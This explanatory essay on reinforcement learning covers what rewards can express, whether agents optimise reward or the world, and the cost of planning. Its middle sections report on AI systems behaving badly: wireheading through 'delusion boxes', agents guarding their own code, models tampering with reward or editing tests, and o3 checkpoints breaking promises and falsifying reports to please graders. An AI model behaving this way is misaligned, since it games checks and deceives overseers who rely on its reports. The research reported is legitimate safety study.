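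Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. In the bathroom, blue is better after red in the kitchen, and red is better after blue. A discount can shrink the gap between two futures but can't reverse it. Abel and colleagues also prove that the task "always move in the same direction" can't be expressed on a grid. It has the same problem, since the right move depends on earlier moves.

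Abel and colleagues give another kind of example, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies. Bowling and colleagues do not count this against the reward hypothesis, because both policies produce the same histories and a person with preferences over histories has no reason to prefer either. That seems right, at least if the starting state and the environment are certain not to change.

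### Risk aversion and the running total

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that has a 50% chance of earning 11 and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious owner may prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model this caution with a utility function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble an expected utility of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

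If this were the only choice the robot ever made, the designer could use the square roots as rewards. But rewards accumulate over repeated choices. If the robot has already earned 100, the certain option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √111 + 0.5 × √100 ≈ 10.27, so the gamble is better. The gamble becomes the better option once the running total passes about 10. This breaks memorylessness, because the robot could face the same choice in the same state and need to choose differently depending on what it has earned.

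Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another reward's return, unless the original reward is trivial. The ranking includes trajectories that a particular environment rules out. A Markov reward with such a return can exist in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, but the state there already records the whole past.

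The fixed discount matters to these results. Another common risk-averse utility is 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the undiscounted total and α sets the degree of caution. If a step earns x, this utility equals

(1 − e^(−αx)) + e^(−αx) × (utility of what follows),

which has the form of the Markov Reward Theorem as long as x is never negative. With α = 0.1, a step that earns 5 has a reward of 0.39 and multiplies the utility of everything after it by 0.61. An owner with this utility prefers the certain 5 to the gamble whatever the running total is. Skalse and Abate correctly list exponential utility as inexpressible, but only because their discount is the same for every step.

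All of these owners meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. People who choose as in the Allais paradox violate one of them, independence, so no utility function over histories fits their choices.

### A test that a computer can run

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a task in a finite environment, if the designer knows the transition probabilities. The algorithm treats the reward for each state–action pair as an unknown. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these rewards, where each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted.

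The designer lists the acceptable policies. The algorithm then looks for rewards that give all of them the same value and give every neighbouring policy a value at least ε lower. A neighbouring policy is an unacceptable one that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm outputs those rewards. If not, no Markov reward expresses the task.

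In the mop example, using red in both rooms must be worth less than switching to blue in the bathroom, so B(red) + ε ≤ B(blue). Using blue in both must be worth less than switching to red in the bathroom, so B(blue) + ε ≤ B(red). Adding the two inequalities gives ε ≤ 0, and the algorithm reports failure.

The same approach works for two richer kinds of task, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three kinds, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. The running time is polynomial in every case if the rewards can take any value, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the designer can use only a fixed, finite set of reward values.

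Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The environments were tiny, with four states and three actions by default, which allows 81 deterministic policies. The researchers varied six features, including the number of states, the discount and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. Many tasks that were inexpressible when the acceptable policies had to be exactly equal became expressible under the looser criterion. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble anything a real owner would want, so these results don't show how often practical tasks are inexpressible.

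In a second experiment, the algorithm designed a reward for a four-by-three grid world with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. The comparison favours the designed reward, because constructing it required knowing the acceptable policies in advance.

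The designer needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. If the designer can list the possible environments, the algorithm can search for one reward that works in all of them.

### Ranking every policy

Whether a task passes also depends on how much of the owner's ranking the reward has to match. If a task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, every task passes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the policy and −1 otherwise. This requires already having the policy, in which case the designer has little use for a learning agent.

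Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies as the owner does, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. The reward must therefore give the right ranking of the imperfect policies that training does find.

Suppose the owner puts safety first and considers dirt only to break ties. A penalty of 1,000 for breaking a vase may well make the right policy optimal, but it can still rank imperfect policies wrongly. Suppose one imperfect policy removes one more piece of dirt than another, but has an extra 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking a vase. The extra risk lowers the expected reward by 0.2 and removing the extra dirt raises it by 1, so the riskier policy ranks higher. With a penalty of a million, the same thing happens whenever the extra risk is below 1 in a million.

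Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking from a multi-objective task only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining individuals' utilities into a group's. It rules out four natural ways of combining objectives, except in trivial cases:

- putting the objectives in strict order of priority
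- maximising whichever objective does worst
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold

A weighted sum of the room scores cannot express every preference. Suppose one policy scores 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. An owner who judges a policy by its worse room prefers the third, but with any positive weights, at least one of the other two has a higher weighted sum.

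Constraints on averages can even break independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a different example. Suppose the owner wants the robot to remove as much dirt as possible, provided that the average spare charge is not negative. Plan A removes one piece and ends with no spare charge. Plan B removes three pieces but ends one unit short, so the owner prefers A. Now mix each plan equally with plan C, which removes nothing and leaves two units to spare. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with B removes more dirt, so the owner's preference reverses.

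The last class of tasks that Skalse and Abate study, which they call *modal*, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". The robot need not return, but it should avoid going through a door that might lock behind it. In a known house, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state with no way back. But except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment. Skalse and Abate regard this as a serious limitation, because listing the states to penalise requires detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is meant not to need. The failure is weaker than the one in the mop example, since a robot that learned a good map of the house could work out which states to penalise.

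It is also unclear how much any of these failures matters. Skalse and Abate leave open how badly an agent can do if its designer uses the closest available Markov reward.

### The dispute over "reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is about describing goals. "Reward is enough", a 2021 article by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. In a discussion that AIhub published, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to summarise this as the claim that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general setting will become generally intelligent.

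*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects that the reward in this proposal is a single number. Vamplew and colleagues quote Silver and his co-authors as writing that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", and that separate treatments of these cases don't generalise. They reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, like the balanced policy above, and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

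Another argument for keeping rewards separate is that it helps an agent adapt when preferences change, even if a scalar reward could express those preferences. A cleaning robot that learns separately about dirt, noise and battery use can adapt almost at once when its owner has a baby and starts to care more about noise. A robot that has seen only the combined reward has no record of how noisy each action was.

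Vamplew and colleagues add that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance, which matter over different time scales. They accept that evolution optimises a single quantity, reproductive fitness, and that a scalar reward can account for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. An agent with a list of rewards still has to choose one action, so something must rank its options. If that ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a single number for each history can represent it, however many drives went into it. Silver et al. are therefore right about risk aversion only if the state may include the running total. Enlarging the state does not help with strict priorities, because they violate the continuity condition. If protecting a vase strictly outranks cleaning a room, no chance of a cleaner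 room can make up for any extra risk to the vase.

Another objection concerns the completeness condition, which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. Anyone who writes down a reward assumes that they can. The paper doesn't recommend giving up rewards, but it says designers should know what the axioms exclude and be open to other ways of specifying goals.

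### Adding memory to the state

Many of the failures disappear if the state includes more of the past. For the mops, the state only has to record which mop the robot used last, with a reward of 1 whenever the next room gets the other one. For the square-root owner, the state must include the running total W, and a step that earns x has a reward of √(W + x) − √W. At W = 0, the certain 5 gives a reward of 2.24 and the gamble gives 1.66 on average. At W = 100, the certain 5 gives about 0.247 and the gamble about 0.268 on average, so the robot switches to the gamble when it should.

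Storing the running total can greatly increase the number of states in which the robot has to learn what to do. If the total can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, the robot's 32 states become 32,032. The robot must also have access to the total. A designer's code could compute the right reward from a total that the robot can't access, but the robot still couldn't tell when to gamble.

Designers usually choose the extra memory by hand. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives it from the preferences instead, for problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories share an entry in memory if they end in the same physical state, each plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and both conditions still hold after any further step the histories share. Haskell proves that, under his axioms, no smaller memory allows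 the preferences to be evaluated step by step. In the mop example, the method would keep the colour of only the last mop. Haskell's framework allows more general ways of combining present and future than a sum, so the memory it finds doesn't guarantee that a summed reward exists. The framework also still requires complete and transitive preferences.

Adding memory can't make the constraint in the spare-charge example expressible as a scalar reward, because the constraint is on an average over many possible runs, and a record of a single run doesn't contain that average.

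When a scalar reward cannot express the preferences, a designer can use a different formalism, but none is obviously best. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and order them by which rankings of policies each can express. Reward machines, long-run average rewards and linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "never" and "eventually") can each express a task that the other two cannot. The formalisms at the top of the ordering can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they allow dynamic programming, the state-by-state calculation of values. Abel and Ho therefore suggest judging a notation for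 goals by how easily an agent can compute with it as well as by what it can express.

If a task passes these tests, a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues deliberately do not consider how the reward affects learning, and an agent trained on a suitable reward may still optimise something else.

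## Checking what the agent optimises: the world, the signal or something it learned

What the finished robot pursues depends on how it uses the reward, and three designs use it differently:

- A *reward planner* predicts the rewards that each plan will bring to its input, adds them up and carries out the plan with the highest total.
- A *utility planner* predicts what each plan will do to the room, scores the predicted rooms with the utility function it has now, and carries out the plan with the highest score.
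- A *trained policy* has parameters that reward adjusted during training, but it need not receive any reward when it acts.

All three may clean an ordinary room in the same way. Suppose a chip computes the reward from the camera image, and the robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The reward planner predicts that doing this will bring full reward at every step, so it tapes the photograph over the lens. The utility planner predicts that doing this will leave the room dirty and the camera covered, gives that outcome a low score and keeps cleaning. The trained policy could do either, depending on what it learned in training.

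### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs a *delusion box*. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action for the environment and a small program d for the box. When the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o). The initial program passes observations through unchanged, so the box has no effect until the agent reprograms it. (Using such a box is a form of *wireheading*, a name that comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their brains' reward centres.)

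Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI. For the reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 inside the observation. The box can replace that number with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it ignores a box that does exist. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Ignoring the box is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because a world without a box might give a reward of 1 at every step. So the agent uses the box at the latest when P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to

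P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.4 a step from cleaning switches to the box once P passes 0.625. One that expects 0.9 switches only once P passes about 0.91, but if the box is real, exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for reaching a goal, halved for each step of delay, and judges success by its observations. If cleaning the room takes seven steps and a single forged observation would meet the goal, this agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 2¹⁻⁷, or 1/64. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable stream. Both agents have to overwrite what they see, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still observe the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments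 as it can, gets no lasting benefit from the box, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from the output of its own program.

Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are informal arguments more than full proofs. The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive of the four because it already has a utility function and still uses the box. Replacing a reward with a utility function therefore does not help if the utility function scores observations.

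Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something replaces the program that controls the box. A cleaning robot in that position would guard its hardware instead of cleaning.

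### Putting utility over the modelled world

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that reinforcement learning defines agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. His alternative gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it updates with evidence. The agent scores a possible future by averaging its utility across the pool, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a cleaning robot gives a 70% chance to "only the floor matters" and 30% to "noise matters too". A loud, thorough clean scores 1 on the first function and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.7. A quieter clean that scores 0.9 and 0.8 averages 0.87, so the robot cleans quietly. Taping over its camera would score badly on both functions because the floor would stay dirty.

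Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a calculation in two steps. The agent first finds the program that best explains its actions and observations so far, with a preference for short programs. It then computes utility from the internal state of that model and averages over whatever it is unsure of:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the learned model, and the sum runs over every sequence z of internal states that the model could have gone through.

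In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains something like a switch, which moves to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. At each step the agent sees the switch and guesses its next position, and a correct guess has a utility of 1. The agent is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It also has a delusion box, which could show it a switch that always agreed with its guesses. But the utility depends on the switch in the agent's model of the environment. The agent leaves the box off because using it would mean losing track of the real switch, and its average would fall to 0.5.

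The agent has an incentive to keep observing because it needs to keep its estimates accurate. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with a correct model gains nothing from further observation.

An agent might instead rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if its discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the rewrite by its present utility function. If the robot replaced "the room is clean" with "everything is fine", it would stop cleaning, and its present function gives a dirty room a low score. The proof also covers utility functions over observations, so an agent with a badly chosen objective will also keep its objective.

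### When the model is wrong

A utility planner needs a model that contains the things its utility function refers to. The designer has to write the function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts as a description, such as "dirt on the floor", that the agent must match to something in the model. The description may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard accepts that his method cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there.

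The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair, to show that inaccurate models cause failures much simpler than wireheading. A planner is especially likely to act on errors that make a plan look better than it is, because it selects the plan with the highest predicted utility. Suppose 100 plans would all leave the room with a utility of 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the selected plan will have a predicted utility of about 0.75 and a true utility of 0.5. Systematic gaps in the model are worse, because if it leaves out the space under the rug, for example, pushing dirt there always counts as cleaning.

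The same problem affects the delusion box. Hibbard's agents learn during a training period which actions override their observations, and they avoid those actions because they know what they do. A utility planner that had not learned how tape affects a lens might cover its camera with tape and record the room as clean.

### Optimised for reward without optimising it

Dewey's objection applies to the reward planner, which maximises reward by construction. Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) argues that a trained policy is different, because a process can optimise a system *for* something that the system does not itself pursue. Engineers optimise bottle caps to seal bottles, but the caps do not pursue any goal. Natural selection optimised humans for replication, but people mostly pursue other things, such as having a family or leaving a legacy. Mikulik remarks that donating sperm or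 eggs would be far more common if people cared about replication itself.

He gives the example of an agent that learns to solve mazes. It receives reward for reaching the exit, and in training every exit door is red. The designer then freezes the policy and puts the agent in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may still find the exits, it may break down and walk into walls, or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. All three outcomes are consistent with a perfect training record, and in the last case it seems natural to call red things the agent's goal, although the reward was always for reaching exits.

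Reward affects such a policy by changing its parameters. Suppose the robot vacuums with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a parameter that starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The robot vacuums and gets a return of 1. A basic *policy-gradient* algorithm, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them, adds (step size) × (return) × (1 − p) to x. With a step size of 1, x rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. The next time the robot chooses, it computes p from x alone, so the earlier reward affects that choice only through the change it made to x.

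An agent can pursue something it has no direct access to. In another of Hibbard's examples, the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes, and the agent still succeeds by inferring that variable from two others. A policy could likewise contain a representation of reward and act to increase it. Mikulik therefore goes too far in concluding that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective because the policy has no direct access to it. But Mikulik is right that training on a reward does not guarantee a policy that pursues it, so a designer can't tell from the reward function alone what the policy pursues.

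In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the stronger claim that reward is not the optimisation target. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the robot gets a reward after its policy has registered "dirt ahead" and started the vacuum, training strengthens the link between registering dirt and starting the vacuum. Suppose the robot then works out that a button on its back also delivers reward. Training has never strengthened pressing the button. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and make it neglect the floor. If it already pursues clean floors, it has a reason not to press the button.

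Accidentally pressing the button early in training would strengthen the agent's tendency to press it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. He applied the argument mainly to policy-gradient training and accepted that AIXI would maximise its reward input.

### Why training may favour reward-seeking

The main reply is that a capable policy can model its own training process and come to pursue reward, and that training would favour it for doing so. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern inside the AI that favours whichever actions the AI believes will lead to high reward. The post compares the prediction that AIs will pursue reward with predictions that they will have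 a mixture of context-dependent habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three have the same justification, which is that an AI with any of these motives can behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

The simplest hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, a post on the same question, is that patterns of thought that correlate with high reward grow during training. As a toy model, suppose the robot's policy starts with a weight of 99 on pursuing clean floors and 1 on pursuing reward. Each round of training multiplies a motive's weight by e raised to the average reward it earns. If both motives earn 1.00, the ratio stays at 99 to 1. Now suppose the grader, the process that scores the robot in training, sometimes misses dirt under the sofa. When the robot pursues reward, it skips that dirt, saves time and earns 1.01. The reward motive then overtakes the other after about 460 rounds.

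Turner pointed out that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it, such as clean floors, so selection gives reward-seeking no special advantage. In the toy model, this is true while the grader is accurate, but a flawed grader gives reward-seeking an advantage that depends on how often the flaws matter.

What an agent learns to optimise also depends on its starting weights. In his original argument, Turner assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since withdrawn that part of the argument. He still expects that ordinary training will not produce a system that seeks the reward signal for its own sake.

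More varied training could correct the maze agent, because going to red objects would lose reward in mazes with blue doors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also gets high reward in the new environments, so training would not penalise it.

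Reward is also only one of the targets an agent might have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motivations are at least as plausible as wanting high reward on the current task, and carry different risks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that an AI may change its motives by reflecting on them, an important influence that an explanation based on selection leaves out.

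### Experiments on learned goals

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment resembling Mikulik's maze, in which agents were trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the agents were rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and they learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. They had learned a proxy from the game world, and the experiment provides no evidence that they represented the reward process.

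Language models can represent the reward signal, and they often exploit it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that allows tampering with the reward, and finds that models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to use them. But exploiting a loophole doesn't show what a model is pursuing, because it may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without any general tendency to pursue reward.

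Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the general tendency by changing what a model believed about its grader while keeping the task fixed. They trained models further on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and other documents written as if a certain claim were true. They chose training over prompting because a model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

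Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU law. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

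gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate when users want them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's training.

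They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could finish the task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

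| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The large effect therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

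The method also identified models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The grader's average advantage over the three other authorities in one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for one based on Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader wants, but they do not refute Turner's narrower claim about the reward signal. In the promise test, pleasing the grader and finishing the task required the same action, so no model had to choose between getting the reward and finishing the task. The quotation marks are harder to explain as an attempt to finish the task, since they do not help with it.

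The evidence of growth also comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly concludes of o3's reasoning about reward that "we can't tell what it is".

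Mikulik favours looking inside the model, which helps somewhat. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation affected the model's choices, but it does not identify the final goal either.

### Changing the signal or the world

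A tester can apply the same logic to the cleaning robot by changing either the signal or the world while keeping the other fixed. To change the signal, the tester sets the chip to give reward for parking by the door, lets the robot learn of the change, and leaves the room as it was. To change the world, the tester adds dirt in a corner that the chip's reward doesn't cover, and makes sure the robot can see the dirt and knows that removing it brings no reward.

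| Test | What the robot does | What this suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward, same room | Parks by the door | It acts on its beliefs about reward | It may have inferred that the owner now wants it there, or want reward only as a means |
| New reward, same room | Keeps cleaning | It pursues clean floors or something that went with them in training | It may not have believed the change, or may have recognised a test |
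| Extra dirt, same reward | Cleans the corner | Dirt matters to it apart from reward | It may vacuum anything dark, or suspect that somebody will check |
| Extra dirt, same reward | Ignores the corner | It may be seeking reward | It may have learned to clean only the places where it found dirt in training |

The tester has to observe the robot before any further training, because a learning algorithm will eventually change the policy under a new reward, whatever the robot was pursuing before. The robot's beliefs matter as much as the signal, because a frozen policy with no reward input cannot respond to a reprogrammed chip it doesn't know about. To separate a goal from a proxy, the tester should also vary the features that accompanied dirt in training. Dark but clean patches on the floor would serve the same purpose as the red objects in Mikulik's maze.

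A planner can pass these tests because it didn't consider the alternative. If taping over the camera is a fifth action, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 plans of eight steps, and a robot that checks only a few hundred of them may never evaluate one that uses the tape. The same reward planner might choose the tape after the owner installs a faster processor.

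## Choosing an action when not every reachable one can be evaluated

A robot that checks only a few hundred of its 390,625 plans needs a way to choose which ones to check. The textbook rule of scoring every option and taking the best soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. The table assumes that scoring one option takes a microsecond.

| Actions at each step | Steps ahead | Options to score | Time needed |
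|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 12 | 10¹² | 11.6 days |
| 5²⁰ (twenty joints with five settings each) | 1 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3 years |

If an agent has ten actions to choose from at each step, a computer that is a hundred times faster lets it look only two steps further ahead in the same time. In another example, a robot with twenty joints needs three years to compare its options for a single move. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

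Learning can require the same comparison. *Q-learning*, a widely used algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over every action b available in s′. The agent therefore searches all its actions once to choose a move and again to learn from it.

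### Using learned values instead of looking ahead

If the agent has accurate action values, it doesn't need to simulate sequences of actions. With ten actions available at each step, it makes ten evaluations instead of the 10¹⁰ needed to compare every ten-step sequence, because each value summarises what is likely to follow. Most of the computation moves to training, and the quality of the agent's choices depends on how accurate its estimates are.

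Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, show that if an agent's choice in every state is worth at most β less than the best action there, its total loss is at most β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, losses of 0.1 at each step can add up to a total loss of 10.

An agent can also look a few steps ahead and use learned values at the end of each sequence. If the learned values are wrong by at most e, exact look-ahead over H steps reduces the error to at most γᴴe. With γ = 0.9, ten steps reduce this bound to about 35% of e, but with ten actions available at each step there are again 10¹⁰ sequences to evaluate.

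Learned values let the agent with twenty joints score any particular move quickly, but it still has 9.5 × 10¹³ moves to score.

### Sampling the possible outcomes

When outcomes are random, an exact planner has to consider every state that an action might lead to. The *sparse sampling* algorithm of Kearns and colleagues considers only a sample. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. To choose an action, the algorithm does the following:

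1. It tries each of the k actions C times in the simulator, starting from the current state.
2. It repeats this from every state it reaches, until it is H steps ahead.
3. It gives the final states a value of 0, or a learned estimate if it has one.
4. It works backwards, averaging the C results for each action and keeping the value of the best action at each state.

The amount of computation is proportional to (kC)ᴴ, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The choice depends only on averages, which are easier to estimate from a small sample than the full range of what could happen. If the cleaning robot knocks over a bowl of beads, the beads can land in billions of arrangements, but a few dozen simulated spills may be enough to estimate the average cleaning time.

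The amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and three samples of each, looking five steps ahead produces about 250,000 final states, and looking ten steps ahead produces 62 billion. Three samples are also far too few for the algorithm's guarantee. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, so that no return can exceed 10, and the designer wants a policy within 1 of the optimum. The theorem requires a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action, which gives a tree with roughly 10⁹⁰⁰ final states. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to about its square root, which is still far too long to be practical.

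Methods that cover every state have the opposite strengths. According to Rawat, the best of them need a number of samples proportional to

(states × actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where ε is the permitted loss. For the cleaning robot with 32 states, the same γ and the same ε = 1, this comes to 128,000, ignoring constant factors. For Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, it is out of reach.

Some problems require less computation than the general formula implies. If every action has only one possible outcome, one sample per action is enough and the tree grows as kᴴ. If the planner also merges branches that reach the same state after the same number of steps, the cleaning robot's tree has at most 32 states at each level.

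Without such structure, no planner can avoid exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each of H steps, and only one randomly chosen endpoint has a reward. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is. With H = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion endpoints, and a planner that checks only a small fraction of them will probably miss the reward.

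### Why a compact value function may not be enough

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) studies planning when values have a simple form, unlike the hidden reward, which follows no pattern. The optimal value of an action is a weighted sum of d features, and the planner can compute the features but doesn't know the weights. For example, the value might be 3 × (dirt within reach) + 0.5 × (remaining charge). The planner has only d weights to find, however many states there are.

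They prove that any planner with a reliable guarantee may still need a number of simulator calls exponential in d or H, whichever gives fewer calls. With discounting and no fixed horizon, the number of calls is exponential in d.

The planner could solve for the weights if it could measure the optimal values of d suitable actions, but the simulator returns only the next reward and state, and measuring an optimal value requires knowing how to act well afterwards. No actions follow the last step, so the planner could estimate values there directly. The proof prevents this by making the rewards at that step random and the differences between actions exponentially small. At every step the planner also has a huge set of actions whose features are almost unrelated to one another, so trying one reveals little about the rest.

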